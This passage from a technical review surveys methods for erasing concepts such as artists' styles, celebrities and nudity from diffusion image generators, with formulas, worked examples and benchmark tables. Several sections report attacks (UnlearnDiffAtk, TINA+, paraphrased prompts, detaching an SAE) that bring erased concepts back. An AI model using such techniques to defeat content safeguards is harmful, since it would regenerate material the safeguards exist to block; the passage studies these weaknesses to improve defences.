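Image quality holds up when as many as 100 artists are removed from the model, but it has collapsed by the time 500 are removed. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that the model needs to keep some minimum number of artists to retain its general ability to generate images.

These figures do not show whether the artists' styles are gone. With 100 artists to erase and 900 to preserve, most terms in the objective favour keeping the old matrix. The best compromise may therefore stay close to it, which protects image quality but could leave some styles in place.

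A test on celebrities suggests that incomplete erasure is a real problem. In *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used UCE to erase 10, 50 and 100 celebrities, then ran a face detector on pictures generated from their names. The detector still recognised 2.5% of the erased faces after 10 erasures, 38.9% after 50 and 58.7% after 100.

Sun and colleagues blame the way UCE changes the matrix. Adding a correction to W alters both the lengths of its columns and the angles between them. In a small experiment, they halved all the weights and the model still drew a cat when prompted for one. When they rotated all the columns together, the picture no longer showed a normal cat, and when they rotated each column separately, image quality collapsed. They conclude that the directions of the columns carry the concepts and that the angles between columns must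 stay fixed. One animal is thin evidence for such a general rule, but it led them to an edit that only rotates or reflects the whole matrix:

$$\min_{P^TP=I}\ \|PWC_1-WC_*\|^2+\|PWC_0-WC_0\|^2$$

The columns of C₁, C_* and C₀ are the embeddings of the erased concepts, their replacements and the preserved concepts, respectively. This problem also has a direct solution, which uses a singular value decomposition.

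A rotation cannot merge two concepts as UCE does. In the two-dimensional example, it could not send both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (0, 1), because it keeps them at right angles. For long lists, Sun and colleagues therefore relax the goal by pushing the erased concepts as a group towards the space that the replacements span, rather than moving each one to its own replacement. After they erased 100 celebrities in 4.3 seconds, the detector recognised 3.4% of them. It still recognised 94.4% of the celebrities who were not on the list, compared with 76.8% after UCE and 97.5% in the original model.

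*SPEED* (Li et al., 2026) instead restricts the edit to changes that have no effect on the preserved concepts. Under this rule, the neighbour in the example would not move. But preserving both (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6) would rule out every edit, because these two vectors span the plane. SPEED avoids this by preserving only the concepts that the erasure would affect most, and variations of them. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the detector still recognised 5.2% of 100 celebrities erased with SPEED.

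Newer methods can remove even more concepts. *Forget Many, Forget Right* (Deng et al., 2026) reports a closed-form edit that can remove up to five times as many concepts as the best earlier method before image quality becomes unacceptable. *Erasing Thousands of Concepts* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit of earlier methods at a few hundred concepts and extends erasure to thousands. Its method models each concept as a distribution instead of a single vector, which is also relevant to the other main weakness of UCE.

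### A concept's name and its visual content

UCE changes the output for the embedding of a few words, such as "Van Gogh". A prompt that evokes the same concept in other words may have a quite different embedding. According to *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models*, an ICML 2026 paper, such prompts consistently get past closed-form edits based on a few short phrases.

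The two-dimensional example shows why once we add a third dimension that the first edit leaves unchanged. Suppose a paraphrase of the erased concept has the embedding (0.28, 0, 0.96). The edit turns it into (0, 0.28, 0.96), which is still very close to the original, so the model will probably draw much the same picture as before. The size of the change depends on how much a vector overlaps with the erased one, not on whether it refers to the same concept, so the edit changed the neighbour but hardly affects the paraphrase.

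Nudity is an example of this effect, because many prompts produce nude images without mentioning nudity. Gandikota and colleagues tested UCE on 4,703 prompts from I2P, a benchmark of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. Erasing "nudity" reduced the number of nude images by only 49%, whereas erasing an object's name removed nearly all pictures of that object. ESD-u, which changes the layers outside cross-attention, reduced nude images by 64%. The comparison with objects is rough because the measures and replacement targets differ.

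Specifying the concept better could mean collecting more phrases for it, recording what happens inside the model while it generates the concept, or using pictures. Several methods from 2026 use one or more of these approaches.

### Recording activations while the model draws

*Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models* (Moon, Jun and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the ICML paper, uses the output of each cross-attention layer. This output is an average of the token values, with weights that depend on the half-finished image, so it reflects that image as well as the prompt.

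To erase Pikachu, the CASE method starts with six prompts such as "a photo of Pikachu". It runs each prompt from 10 random latents for 10 denoising steps and averages each layer's output over all positions at each step, which gives 600 vectors per layer. It then uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions of these vectors, keeping enough to account for 95% of the variance. CASE does the same with prompts for nine other characters that the model should still be able to draw.

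Let P_F be the projection onto the directions for Pikachu and P_R the projection onto the directions for the other characters. CASE multiplies both W_K and W_V by

$$E=I-P_F(I-P_R)$$

E leaves any vector within the preserved directions unchanged. For any other vector, E takes the part outside the preserved directions, projects it onto the Pikachu directions, and subtracts the result from the original vector. For example, if (1, 0) is to be erased and (0.8, 0.6) preserved, E leaves (0.8, 0.6) unchanged but only shortens (1, 0) to (0.64, 0). When erasing and preserving conflict, UCE compromises on all its goals, whereas CASE gives priority to the preserved concepts, which weakens the erasure. The recorded outputs are averages of values, so it is not clear why the same projection should also work for the keys.

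Before editing anything, Moon and colleagues checked whether activations cover more phrasings than text embeddings do. They built one set of directions from the text embeddings of the six prompts and another from the activations. For each set, they trained a simple classifier to recognise the concept and tested it on new, more varied prompts. The activation classifier found about five times as many of the prompts that expressed the concept. This measure ignores false alarms, so the results of the edit itself are stronger evidence.

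Those results come from 10,000 varied prompts per erased concept. CURE, an earlier method, builds a similar projection from text embeddings, which makes it the most informative comparison. Each cell gives the percentage of images in which a detector found the erased concept, followed by the percentage in which it found other concepts of the same kind when the prompt asked for them:

| Erased concepts | Original model | UCE | CURE | CASE |
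|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three painters' styles | 65.5 / 63.6 | 37.2 / 14.0 | 42.7 / 58.7 | 20.7 / 60.1 |
| Three cartoon characters | 85.5 / 66.3 | 1.1 / 48.2 | 46.3 / 58.3 | 7.7 / 59.8 |
| Three celebrities | 68.5 / 62.1 | 0.2 / 47.4 | 48.2 / 58.9 | 10.2 / 60.7 |

CASE leaves far less of the erased concepts than CURE does and preserves slightly more of the others, which supports using activations. But UCE, which uses only text, removes characters and celebrities even more thoroughly than CASE. Varied wording alone doesn't get around the removal, but UCE damages other concepts in the process. For painters' styles, UCE does badly at both removing the styles and preserving other concepts.

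The choice of prompts still matters for CASE. When Moon and colleagues replaced the six standard prompts for Pikachu with natural sentences, erasure improved for both activations and text embeddings. Adding more sentences strengthened erasure with text embeddings but damaged other characters, while activations kept erasing well and preserved those characters better. Activations also worked better than text embeddings on two larger models, SDXL and Flux. In all these tests, someone still has to write prompts for the concept before the model can produce activations to record.

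### Using pictures of the concept

*Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called TICoE, which combines many descriptions of a concept with reference images. Unlike UCE and CASE, it retrains the model. A language model first writes varied descriptions of the concept, such as "gothic church" and "church tower" for a church. Each training step mixes the embeddings of these descriptions using random positive weights that add up to 1, so the mixture lies between them.

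The original model also generates pictures from the prompt "a photo of a church". TICoE adds noise to them, resizes their latents to three scales and combines the scales with a small transformer. It then feeds the result into the diffusion network together with the mixed embedding and trains with the ESD loss. Li and colleagues use several scales to help the method separate the concept from other things with a similar shape or setting.

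The main test of TICoE erases "gun". UnlearnDiffAtk, an automatic search for prompts that bring an erased concept back, recovered guns in 36% of cases after UCE, 20% after ESD and 2% after TICoE. A detector recognised 92.1% of cameras after TICoE, almost the same as in the original model (92.5%), compared with 87.3% after UCE. It recognised only 39.7% after Co-Erasing, an earlier method that also uses reference images, apparently because Co-Erasing suppressed visual features that guns and cameras share.

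Most of TICoE's resistance to the attack comes from the varied descriptions. The attack succeeded in 38% of cases without them, and in 16% without the multi-scale images. The exact figure of 2% may be partly luck, because versions with 20 and 40 descriptions gave 12% and 20%. The pictures also don't provide a definition of a gun independent of the word, since the model generated them from a prompt containing the word.

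*VisualErase* defines removal mainly through pairs of training images, one with the concept and one showing the same scene without it. For Van Gogh's style, an image editor turns each of 100 paintings into ten realistic pictures with the same layout, giving 1,000 pairs. For Taylor Swift, the editor replaces her face with an invented one, and for nudity it adds clothes.

Training starts with a noisy version of the first image in a pair and redirects the model towards the second. If z_src and z_ref are the latents of the two images, the noisy latent is z_t = α_t z_src + σ_t ε, where α_t and σ_t set the amounts of image and noise. The model's new target is the noise prediction that would make z_ref the clean image:

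$$\epsilon_{\text{redir}}=\frac{z_t-\alpha_t z_{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_t}$$

For one number in the latent, suppose z_src = 1, z_ref = 0.4, ε = 0.5, α_t = 0.8 and σ_t = 0.6. Then z_t = 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. Predicting the true noise, 0.5, gives (1.1 − 0.3)/0.8 = 1, the value in the painting. Predicting the new target, (1.1 − 0.32)/0.6 = 1.3, gives (1.1 − 0.78)/0.8 = 0.4, the value in the realistic picture.

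VisualErase applies this target twice, once with the original prompt and once with an empty one. Another loss keeps the model's predictions for the realistic pictures unchanged. Training the model to remove Van Gogh's style takes about 14 minutes on one H100 processor.

*VisualErase* uses TINA+ to test whether the visual content is gone. This attack tries to recover the concept by inverting images without any text. TINA+ recovered Van Gogh's style in 76% of cases from the original model, in 46% to 74% after eight other erasure methods, and never after VisualErase. Training only with the original prompts left a recovery rate of 66%, whereas training only with the empty prompt reduced it to 2%. Models that no longer connected the style with the prompt had therefore largely kept the ability to draw it.

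The choice of weights also matters. When VisualErase changed only W_K and W_V, TINA+ still recovered Van Gogh's style in 46% of cases. Changing all the cross-attention weights reduced this to 2%, and changing all the self-attention weights too reduced it to zero. With an empty prompt, the keys and values are the same whatever the image shows, which probably makes it hard to target the style through them. A better list of words would not remove this limit on UCE. A successful edit to W_K and W_V is therefore weak evidence that those matrices represent what a concept looks like.

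Paired pictures make the intended change explicit, but someone still has to choose that change, just as someone has to choose an anchor concept. Turning a Van Gogh painting into a realistic picture removes much more than his brushwork, because the result no longer looks like a painting. Pairing his paintings with impressionist versions of the same scenes, for example, would define his style more narrowly.

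### Editing the text encoder

Concepts can also be erased by changing how the words are encoded before they reach cross-attention. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) retrain only the text encoder's first transformer block, because earlier experiments had traced visual attributes to it. But the block's output consists of basic features that many concepts share. When they pushed that output directly towards random vectors to erase nudity, image quality fell sharply for unrelated prompts.

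Their method, HiRM, therefore changes the weights of the first block but measures the result at the last one, where the encoder has combined the features into a complete meaning. If h_t is the last block's output for token t, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|h_t-c\,s_t\|^2$$

Here T is the number of tokens and c is a scaling factor. The target s_t is either a random direction or the output for a broader concept, such as "Painting" for "Van Gogh". Nudity has no obvious broader concept, so Lee and colleagues estimate a direction for it from pairs such as "naked woman in the apartment" and "woman in the apartment", and subtract that direction from the output for a nudity-related prompt.

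On UnlearnCanvas, the version of HiRM with broader concepts reaches 96.2% unlearning accuracy for both styles and objects. In-domain retention is 92.7% for styles, far above UCE's, and 97.8% for objects, compared with 39.4% for UCE. Diff-QuickFix, an earlier method that edits a single matrix in the first block with a closed-form solution, does about as well on these tests. HiRM's advantage is clearer for nudity. UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity in 53.5% of cases after Diff-QuickFix and in 19.0% after HiRM.

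Because HiRM changes only the encoder, the edited encoder can be used in other generators built on the same one. Lee and colleagues put the version trained on random directions into Flux without further training. On one set of adversarial prompts, the share of nude images fell from 88.4% to 37.9%. Flux also processes the prompt with another encoder, T5, which HiRM leaves unchanged and which may account for some of the remaining nude images. The edit doesn't alter the denoising network, so putting the original encoder back would restore the concept.

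## Removing concepts with sparse autoencoder features

ESD, UCE and their successors change a model's weights, and it is hard to tell from the new weights which internal values represented the concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that represents the generator's activations as a few active features, which researchers can inspect before changing anything. If a feature is active only on horses, reducing its value should remove horses without changing the generator's weights.

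### Why researchers look for features instead of units

Researchers began looking for features because a single unit, which most of this literature calls a neuron, can respond to unrelated concepts. One neuron in the image classifier Inception v1, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). Ablating such a unit in a generator would damage both concepts, as in the earlier example of trees and hedges. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network with too few units for all its concepts represents each concept as a combination of many units. An SAE is meant to recover these combinations.

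Work from October and November 2026 disputes how often a single neuron mixes several concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence and that most neurons can be understood without SAEs (summarised in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*). Cammarata says the cat-and-car neuron responds to a pointed, V-shaped contour, which also occurs in fox faces and some flames. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, which counted positive and negative activations separately, about 90% of neurons had one main job. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning.

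Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what each neuron adds to a language model's output as well as what activates it. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This fits the older observation that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, because a neuron can contribute different concepts on different occasions. That would still be a problem for removing a concept, since ablating the neuron affects all those occasions.

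Most of this evidence comes from language models and image classifiers, so it doesn't establish how much mixing there is in diffusion models. If mixing is rare there too, there is less reason to train an SAE before removing a concept.

### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) trained SAEs on the outputs of cross-attention blocks in a version of Stable Diffusion v1.5 fine-tuned for UnlearnCanvas. Each of these blocks outputs a 16 × 16 grid with 1,280 numbers at each position. The SAE processes each position separately, so one training example is a vector x of those 1,280 numbers, which describes one patch of the half-finished image.

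The encoder compares x with every feature and keeps only the k largest results:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

Here b_pre is a learned offset, and W_enc has one row per feature. There are several times more features than numbers in x, but TopK sets all except k of them to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the features that remain:

$$\hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}$$

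Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the activation, in proportion to the feature's value. Training minimises the error of this reconstruction:

$$L=\|x-\hat x\|^2+\alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

The auxiliary term L_aux deals with dead features, which never get into the top k and so contribute nothing to the reconstruction and never improve. L_aux trains the strongest of these inactive features to produce a separate reconstruction, so they can become useful. During training, Cywiński and Deja also apply the top-k limit to a whole batch instead of each vector, so a vector from the busy centre of a picture can have more active features than one from the border.

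A toy example with two units and three features shows why removing a feature can work better than removing a unit. The features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), W_enc is the transpose of W_dec, b_pre is zero, and only one feature is kept (k = 1). A patch of dog has the activation (1.2, 1.6). The encoder computes 1.2, 1.6 and 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2, keeps the 2, and reconstructs 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) exactly. A patch of grass has the activation (1.5, 0), which the first feature reconstructs exactly. Setting the third feature to zero removes the dog and leaves the grass unchanged, whereas setting the first unit to zero would remove the grass and leave the dog with (0, 1.6).

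Training the SAE requires no labels because its loss does not involve concepts. But the SAE learned from activations for the same concepts it would later help to remove. Cywiński and Deja generated the training pictures from 80 sentences for each of the 20 objects in UnlearnCanvas, each in a plain version and in 50 styles, for a total of 81,600 prompts. SAeUron could also remove some concepts absent from this training, but less accurately.

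### Matching features to concepts and turning them down

After training, nobody knows which of the thousands of features corresponds to horses. SAeUron finds out by comparing activations from pictures with the concept (D_c) and without it (D_¬c). If μ(i, t, D) is the average value of feature i at denoising step t over the set D, its score is

$$\mathrm{score}(i,t,c)=\frac{\mu(i,t,D_c)}{\sum_j\mu(j,t,D_c)}-\frac{\mu(i,t,D_{\neg c})}{\sum_j\mu(j,t,D_{\neg c})}$$

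Suppose all features' averages add up to 120 in both sets. A feature that averages 3 on horse pictures and 0.6 on others scores 3/120 − 0.6/120 = 0.02. A feature that averages 6 on both scores zero, even though it is twice as active on horse pictures as the first.

This step requires concept annotations, which come from the prompts. Cywiński and Deja use 80 prompts for each object and 20 for each style, and count every activation from a prompt about horses as an example of horses.

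They then change the selected features during image generation, at every denoising step and at every position where the feature exceeds its average over all pictures:

$$z_i'=\gamma_c\,\mu(i,t,D_c)\,z_i$$

The multiplier γ_c is negative. Cywiński and Deja set it to −1 for all styles and tune it separately for each object. If the third feature in the toy example has an average of 1 on dogs and γ_c is −5, its value changes from 2 to −10, and the activation changes from (1.2, 1.6) to (−6, −8). They call this ablation, although it makes the feature negative instead of setting it to zero. Such a large change may be needed because other features also hold part of the concept. They then decode the features and add back the part of the original activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, and the generator continues from the result. The part they add back could also contain some information about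 the concept.

Heat maps and a classification test support the match between features and concepts. In the heat maps, the features for butterflies are active on butterflies in different styles, and the features for a brick style are active on the background but not on the object. A nearest-neighbour classifier using an average of only 1.9 selected features per object recognised the object with high accuracy at most denoising steps. However, it also did clearly better than guessing with the same number of randomly chosen features, so other features in the SAE also encode which object is in the picture.

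SAeUron removes styles better than objects. Its average over the three UnlearnCanvas scores is 97.9% for styles and 83.7% for objects. Its lowest score for objects is 76.8%, for cross-domain retention, which means removing an object often spoils the picture's style.

### Training with labels to separate the concepts

Because SAE training has no information about concepts, it may divide one concept among several features, an effect called feature splitting. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *SAEmnesia*, use labels during training to bind each concept to a single feature. They start from an ordinary trained SAE and assign each of the 20 objects and 50 styles the feature with the highest SAeUron score for it. They then continue training with an extra loss for every concept c that is present:

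$$-\log\sigma(v_{i_c})$$

where v is the value of the assigned feature before the top-k step, and σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. If the horse feature has the value 2 on an activation labelled "horse", σ is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the value is −1, σ is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Two other terms reduce the total activity of all features and the correlation between features for objects and features for styles.

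The assignment loss only rewards the horse feature for being active when the label is "horse". It does not directly penalise the feature for responding to cows, and the correlation term does not compare one object with another. Cassano and colleagues acknowledge that similar concepts, such as dogs and cats, still interfere.

Binding concentrates the concepts. For flowers, the highest score of any feature rose from 0.0166 to 0.0404. Tuning also takes fewer trials, because there is only one feature to adjust. Finding an object's best setting takes 7 trials, one for each multiplier, whereas searching over 7 multipliers and up to 30 features takes 210. When Cassano and colleagues removed nine objects from the same model, unlearning accuracy was 92.4%, compared with 64% for SAeUron. But average retention fell to 60.9%, and to 48.4% for SAeUron, so both methods damaged a lot of unrelated content.

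Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, also use labels but let a concept spread over several features. They argue that one feature per concept is too restrictive for combinations such as "dogs in cartoon style". Their method, SAEParate, trains the SAE to give each concept a different overall pattern of features.

For each picture, it first averages the feature values over all positions, giving more weight to positions where cross-attention links the image to the concept's name. This matters because the label applies to the whole picture, and a patch of sky behind a dog says little about dogs. SAEParate then scales each average to length 1 and compares it with those of the other pictures in the batch. For two pictures i and j of the same concept, the loss is

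$$-\log\frac{\exp(u_i^Tu_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(u_i^Tu_k/\tau)}$$

where u is the scaled average and τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities. Suppose τ = 0.1, two dog pictures have a cosine of 0.9, and the only other picture in the batch shows a cat. If the cosine between the first dog and the cat is 0.8, the loss is 0.31. If it is 0.5, the loss is 0.02. Training therefore pushes the patterns for dogs and cats apart.

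SAEParate also gives the encoder an extra nonlinear layer. In a test on some of the objects, an ordinary SAE reached an unlearning accuracy of 58.1%. The new loss raised this to 83.8%, and adding the extra layer as well raised it to 95.6%. The extra layer without the new loss did worse than the ordinary SAE, at 47.6%.

Both methods do better than SAeUron at removing objects, but the two papers disagree about how good SAeUron is:

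| Who measured | Method | Unlearning accuracy (%) | In-domain retention (%) | Cross-domain retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cywiński and Deja | SAeUron | 84.2 | 90.1 | 76.8 |
| Cassano and colleagues | SAeUron | 87.2 | 85.6 | 74.1 |
| Cassano and colleagues | SAEmnesia | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 |
| Kim and colleagues | SAeUron | 78.8 | 95.5 | 95.6 |
| Kim and colleagues | SAEParate | 95.2 | 95.9 | 94.3 |

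Cassano and colleagues reran SAeUron from its published files. In the figures from Kim and colleagues, SAeUron removes less but preserves much more than in that rerun, which would fit a gentler choice of multipliers. In the same figures, SAEParate improves on SAeUron only in removal, and preserves styles slightly less well. The two new methods' gains over SAeUron can't be compared because the SAeUron baselines differ so much.

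SAEParate's advantage is clearest when the target is one combination of style and object. After dogs in cartoon style are removed, for example, the model should still draw cartoon flowers and dogs in ink. SAEParate averaged 94.5% over four scores for removal and retention, compared with 56.9% for SAeUron and 51.6% for SAEmnesia. For this test, SAEParate was trained to treat each combination as a separate concept, with the strongest pressure to separate combinations that share an object or a style. SAEmnesia was not designed for combinations, so Kim and colleagues had to adapt it.

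### Steering with features damages the picture

None of these scores measures whether the pictures still look normal. In *Look But Don't Touch*, Cassano and colleagues examined whether they do with SAEmnesia, SAeUron and two other SAEs. One of those two was G-SAE, which is trained with labels and which they adapted from language models. The other came from SDXL Turbo, a fast generator that can draw an image in a single denoising step.

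They first compared the generator's activations before and after steering, their term for changing features with a negative multiplier. With SAeUron's median multiplier, 27.6% of individual activation values and 51.3% of activation vector lengths fell outside their original distributions. The lengths normally cluster around 100 but reached about 1,000 after steering. In the toy example, multiplying the dog feature by −5 likewise turned a vector of length 2 into one of length 10.

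Cassano and colleagues used Qwen2-VL, a model that accepts images and text, to count pictures with artefacts such as grey blobs, large areas of uniform colour and ghostly silhouettes. They found artefacts in 57% of SAeUron's pictures, compared with 2% of those from the unedited Stable Diffusion model.

Their alternative, patch embedding replacement, uses the features only to find the object. At each denoising step it marks every position where at least one of the concept's features exceeds its average. It then extends the marked area by one position and overwrites each marked activation with one from a random unmarked position in the same picture:

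$$\tilde X_{h,w}=(1-M_{h,w})\,X_{h,w}+M_{h,w}\,X_{h',w'}$$

M is 1 at marked positions and 0 elsewhere, and (h′, w′) is the randomly chosen source position. If a horse stands in a field, activations for grass and sky replace those for the horse. The replacement activations come from the generator, so they have normal values, though they may be in unusual places. The method also has no multiplier to tune.

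| SAE | Pictures with artefacts, steering (%) | Pictures with artefacts, replacement (%) | Unlearning accuracy, steering (%) | Unlearning accuracy, replacement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 57.0 | 16.3 | 87.2 | 85.4 |
| SAEmnesia | 49.8 | 15.5 | 94.7 | 91.4 |
| G-SAE | 43.1 | 22.5 | 78.1 | 94.0 |
| SAE for SDXL Turbo | 61.0 | 8.0 | 13.9 | 14.4 |

For SAeUron and SAEmnesia, replacement removes slightly fewer objects but damages far fewer pictures. It also raises SAeUron's cross-domain retention from 74.1% to 86.6%, probably because artefacts had been hiding the style.

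The difference was even larger when people rated the images than when Qwen2-VL did. On a set of 150 images, 18 raters found artefacts in 90.7% of SAEmnesia's pictures, 10% of those made with replacement and none of the unedited ones. Qwen2-VL's figures for the same images were 39.5%, 14% and 10%. In a second study, 26 people compared pairs of pictures from SAEmnesia with and without replacement. They preferred replacement in 885 of the 927 judgments where they had a preference. In another 231 judgments, about a fifth of the total, they rated both pictures as bad.

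The improvement varies between objects. With SAeUron's features, the share of pictures with artefacts fell from 98.0% to 3.9% when the target was birds, but only from 56.9% to 52.9% for dogs, and it stayed at 31.4% for humans. Cassano and colleagues attribute such differences to how well the SAE detects each object.

Detection is also less complete than the clean-looking masks suggest. When they replaced only the positions that SAeUron's features had marked, unlearning accuracy was 49.1%, compared with 85.4% when they extended the area. In about half the pictures, the classifier still recognised the object even though all its detected patches had been overwritten. Information about an object spreads into neighbouring positions where its features are too weakly active to mark them. Taking each replacement from the nearest unmarked position also worked worse than taking it from a random one,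 perhaps because the nearest patches still contain traces of the object.

Replacement does not protect against hostile prompts either. The prompt-search attack UnlearnDiffAtk reduced SAeUron's unlearning accuracy from 83.7% to 34.2% with steering, and from 84.6% to 28.3% with replacement. Cywiński and Deja had reported only a small drop when they tested the same attack.

In SDXL Turbo, neither method removed the object from most pictures. Unlearning accuracy was about 14% with both, so the classifier still recognised the object in roughly 86% of pictures. Replacement made those pictures much cleaner, but they still showed the object it was meant to remove. The choice of layer may explain this. Cassano and colleagues intervened in a late block, up.0.1, which mainly refines colour and style according to *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026). An earlier block, down.2.1,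 controls the overall composition. Other parts of the network may already have determined that the picture will contain the object by the time the activations reach up.0.1.

### Why a good detector can be a poor control

An SAE uses different weights to detect a feature and to write it back. A row of W_enc determines when the feature is active, and a column of W_dec determines how changing the feature affects the activation. Training tests these weights only on activations that the generator produces by itself, where feature values stay within their natural range. Steering sets a feature to a negative number such as −10, which uses the decoder's direction far outside that range. Cassano and colleagues cite earlier work on language models that found useful edits can require negative feature values, which this kind of SAE is not built to represent.

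The concept autoencoder of Kulkarni and colleagues addresses this directly, because one of its training objectives is that changing a concept value should change the image accordingly. SAeUron, SAEmnesia and SAEParate have no such objective. When they use labels, they train their SAEs to recognise a concept or tell it apart from others, but never to produce a normal picture without it.

Setting the feature to exactly zero would be a gentler test, but it can also fail even when the feature detects the concept perfectly. The feature may respond to something that always accompanies horses, such as a saddle or the setting, so zeroing it leaves the horse in the image. Or several features may each carry enough information for later layers to draw the horse, as with the two window units in the discussion of Shapley values. Accurate detection is evidence that the feature correlates with the concept,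 which is consistent with both possibilities.

The artefacts from steering may come entirely from the size of the push, so they don't rule out that the feature represents horses. Replacement works, but it overwrites all 1,280 numbers at a position, and with them the colour, lighting and texture of that patch as well as the horse. Its success shows that the marked area contains the information needed to draw a horse, but not that the feature itself represents horses. Any other accurate detector, such as a segmentation network or a cross-attention map for the word "horse", could supply a similar mask. A researcher could test whether the SAE's features add anything by comparing removal with masks from each of these sources.

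Neurons in language models show a different balance between the two abilities. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by both what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, but they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The two criteria can give different pictures of the same neuron. One neuron in Part 1 adds the name "John" when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or about who wrote one of the Gospels, but an automatic description of what activates it doesn't mention the name. SAeUron's score corresponds only to the first criterion, because it depends on when a feature is active and not on what the feature does to the picture.

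### Building the feature edit into the weights

SAeUron and similar methods block a concept while the model runs but don't remove the model's ability to draw it, so anyone who has the files can detach the SAE and recover the original generator exactly. Concept Acupuncturist, the method of Xiahou and colleagues, uses SAE features to calculate what a cross-attention block should output without the concept, then retrains the block to produce that output without the SAE.

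The method starts with published SAEs for four blocks of SDXL Turbo and 50 prompts per concept. It rates features with a score like SAeUron's, picks the block that contains the highest-scoring feature, and also selects every other feature in that block that scores at least a fifth as high. It then multiplies the top feature by a negative number, between −5 and −9 depending on the concept, and the others by proportionally smaller amounts. Decoding the result gives the target output for the block.

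Xiahou and colleagues then train only that block. One loss moves the block's output towards the edited targets on prompts with the concept, and another keeps it unchanged on prompts without the concept. Since they record the block's inputs beforehand, they don't need to run the rest of the generator during training, which cuts the training time from about 21 minutes to 11.

The number of features behind a concept varies a lot. In one example, suppressing feature 4913 in the block down.2.1 was enough to remove nudity. For "church", suppressing any one of the five most active features left a church in the picture. Bau and colleagues had the same problem with chairs in a GAN, so moving from units to features doesn't seem to guarantee that a concept has a single location.

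For one-step generation with SDXL Turbo, Xiahou and colleagues measured how often a classifier no longer found the concept:

| Concept | Unedited model (%) | SAeUron (%) | Concept Acupuncturist (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 7.4 | 13.8 | 94.2 |
| Van Gogh's style | 57.7 | 76.9 | 95.9 |
| Church | 1.6 | 50.0 | 84.4 |
| Parachute | 1.6 | 34.0 | 45.6 |
| Average | 17.1 | 43.7 | 80.0 |

The classifier already missed the Van Gogh style in most of the unedited pictures, so the result in that row is less impressive than it looks. The improvement for nudity and churches is large. The average FID is slightly worse than SAeUron's (29.8 against 27.9), so training the block on the edited outputs did not by itself make the pictures better.

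On Stable Diffusion v1.4, SAeUron removed the four concepts in 97.4% of pictures and Concept Acupuncturist in 95.4%, but SAeUron's picture quality was much worse, with an FID of 266.8 compared with 82.3. SAeUron's pictures were probably so damaged that a classifier could hardly have recognized anything in them.

Concept Acupuncturist also sometimes removes the whole person when the target is nudity. Xiahou and colleagues attribute this partly to the strength of the suppression and partly to the lack of a replacement such as "dressed person".

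## Whether the concept is gone, and what else changes

A model whose weights have been edited so that it no longer draws a church on request may still contain most of what it needs to draw one. In *Where Do Erased Concepts Go in Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues distinguish two ways erasure can work. In guidance-based avoidance, a prompt for the concept leads the model to draw something else. In destruction-based removal, the model becomes less likely to draw the concept under any conditions. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, a larger study by the same group, tests which kind of erasure existing methods achieve. Its results also bear on how much each kind damages other concepts.

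### Avoidance and destruction

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model draws picture x from prompt c has two factors:

$$P(x\mid c)\propto P(x)\,P(c\mid x)$$

P(x) is the probability of drawing x without any prompt, and P(c|x) measures how well x fits the prompt. Avoidance mainly changes the second factor, and destruction lowers the first. Suppose that 2% of the pictures a model draws without a prompt contain a church. Either kind of erasure can then make churches vanish when the prompt is "church":

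| | Original model | After avoidance | After destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churches without a prompt | 2% | 2% | 0.0001% |
| Fit of a church picture to the prompt | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.9 |
| Fit of any other picture to the prompt | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.001 |
| Churches with the prompt "church" | 94.8% | 0.002% | 0.09% |

Both erased models would pass a test with ordinary prompts, and the avoiding one would score slightly better. The difference is in the top row, but measuring it directly would take a huge number of unprompted pictures for any concept that rarely appears by chance.

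ESD and UCE both aim for avoidance, because they change how the model responds to the concept's name. Gradient ascent, which Kumari and colleagues tried before settling on anchor concepts, is closer to destruction, because it trains the model to get worse at denoising pictures of the concept.

### Tests for what remains

The larger study used seven methods to erase ten kinds of object and three art styles from Stable Diffusion v1.4. With ordinary prompts, all seven methods seemed to work, because a classifier detected the erased concept in fewer than 5% of the pictures. Lu and colleagues then generated more than 100,000 pictures under less ordinary conditions to find out what remained of the erased concepts.

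In one of their tests, the original model runs the first 5 of 50 denoising steps for a picture of the concept, and the erased model runs the remaining 45. The concept returned in 42.7% of cases after erasure with UCE and in 1.1% after erasure with gradient ascent.

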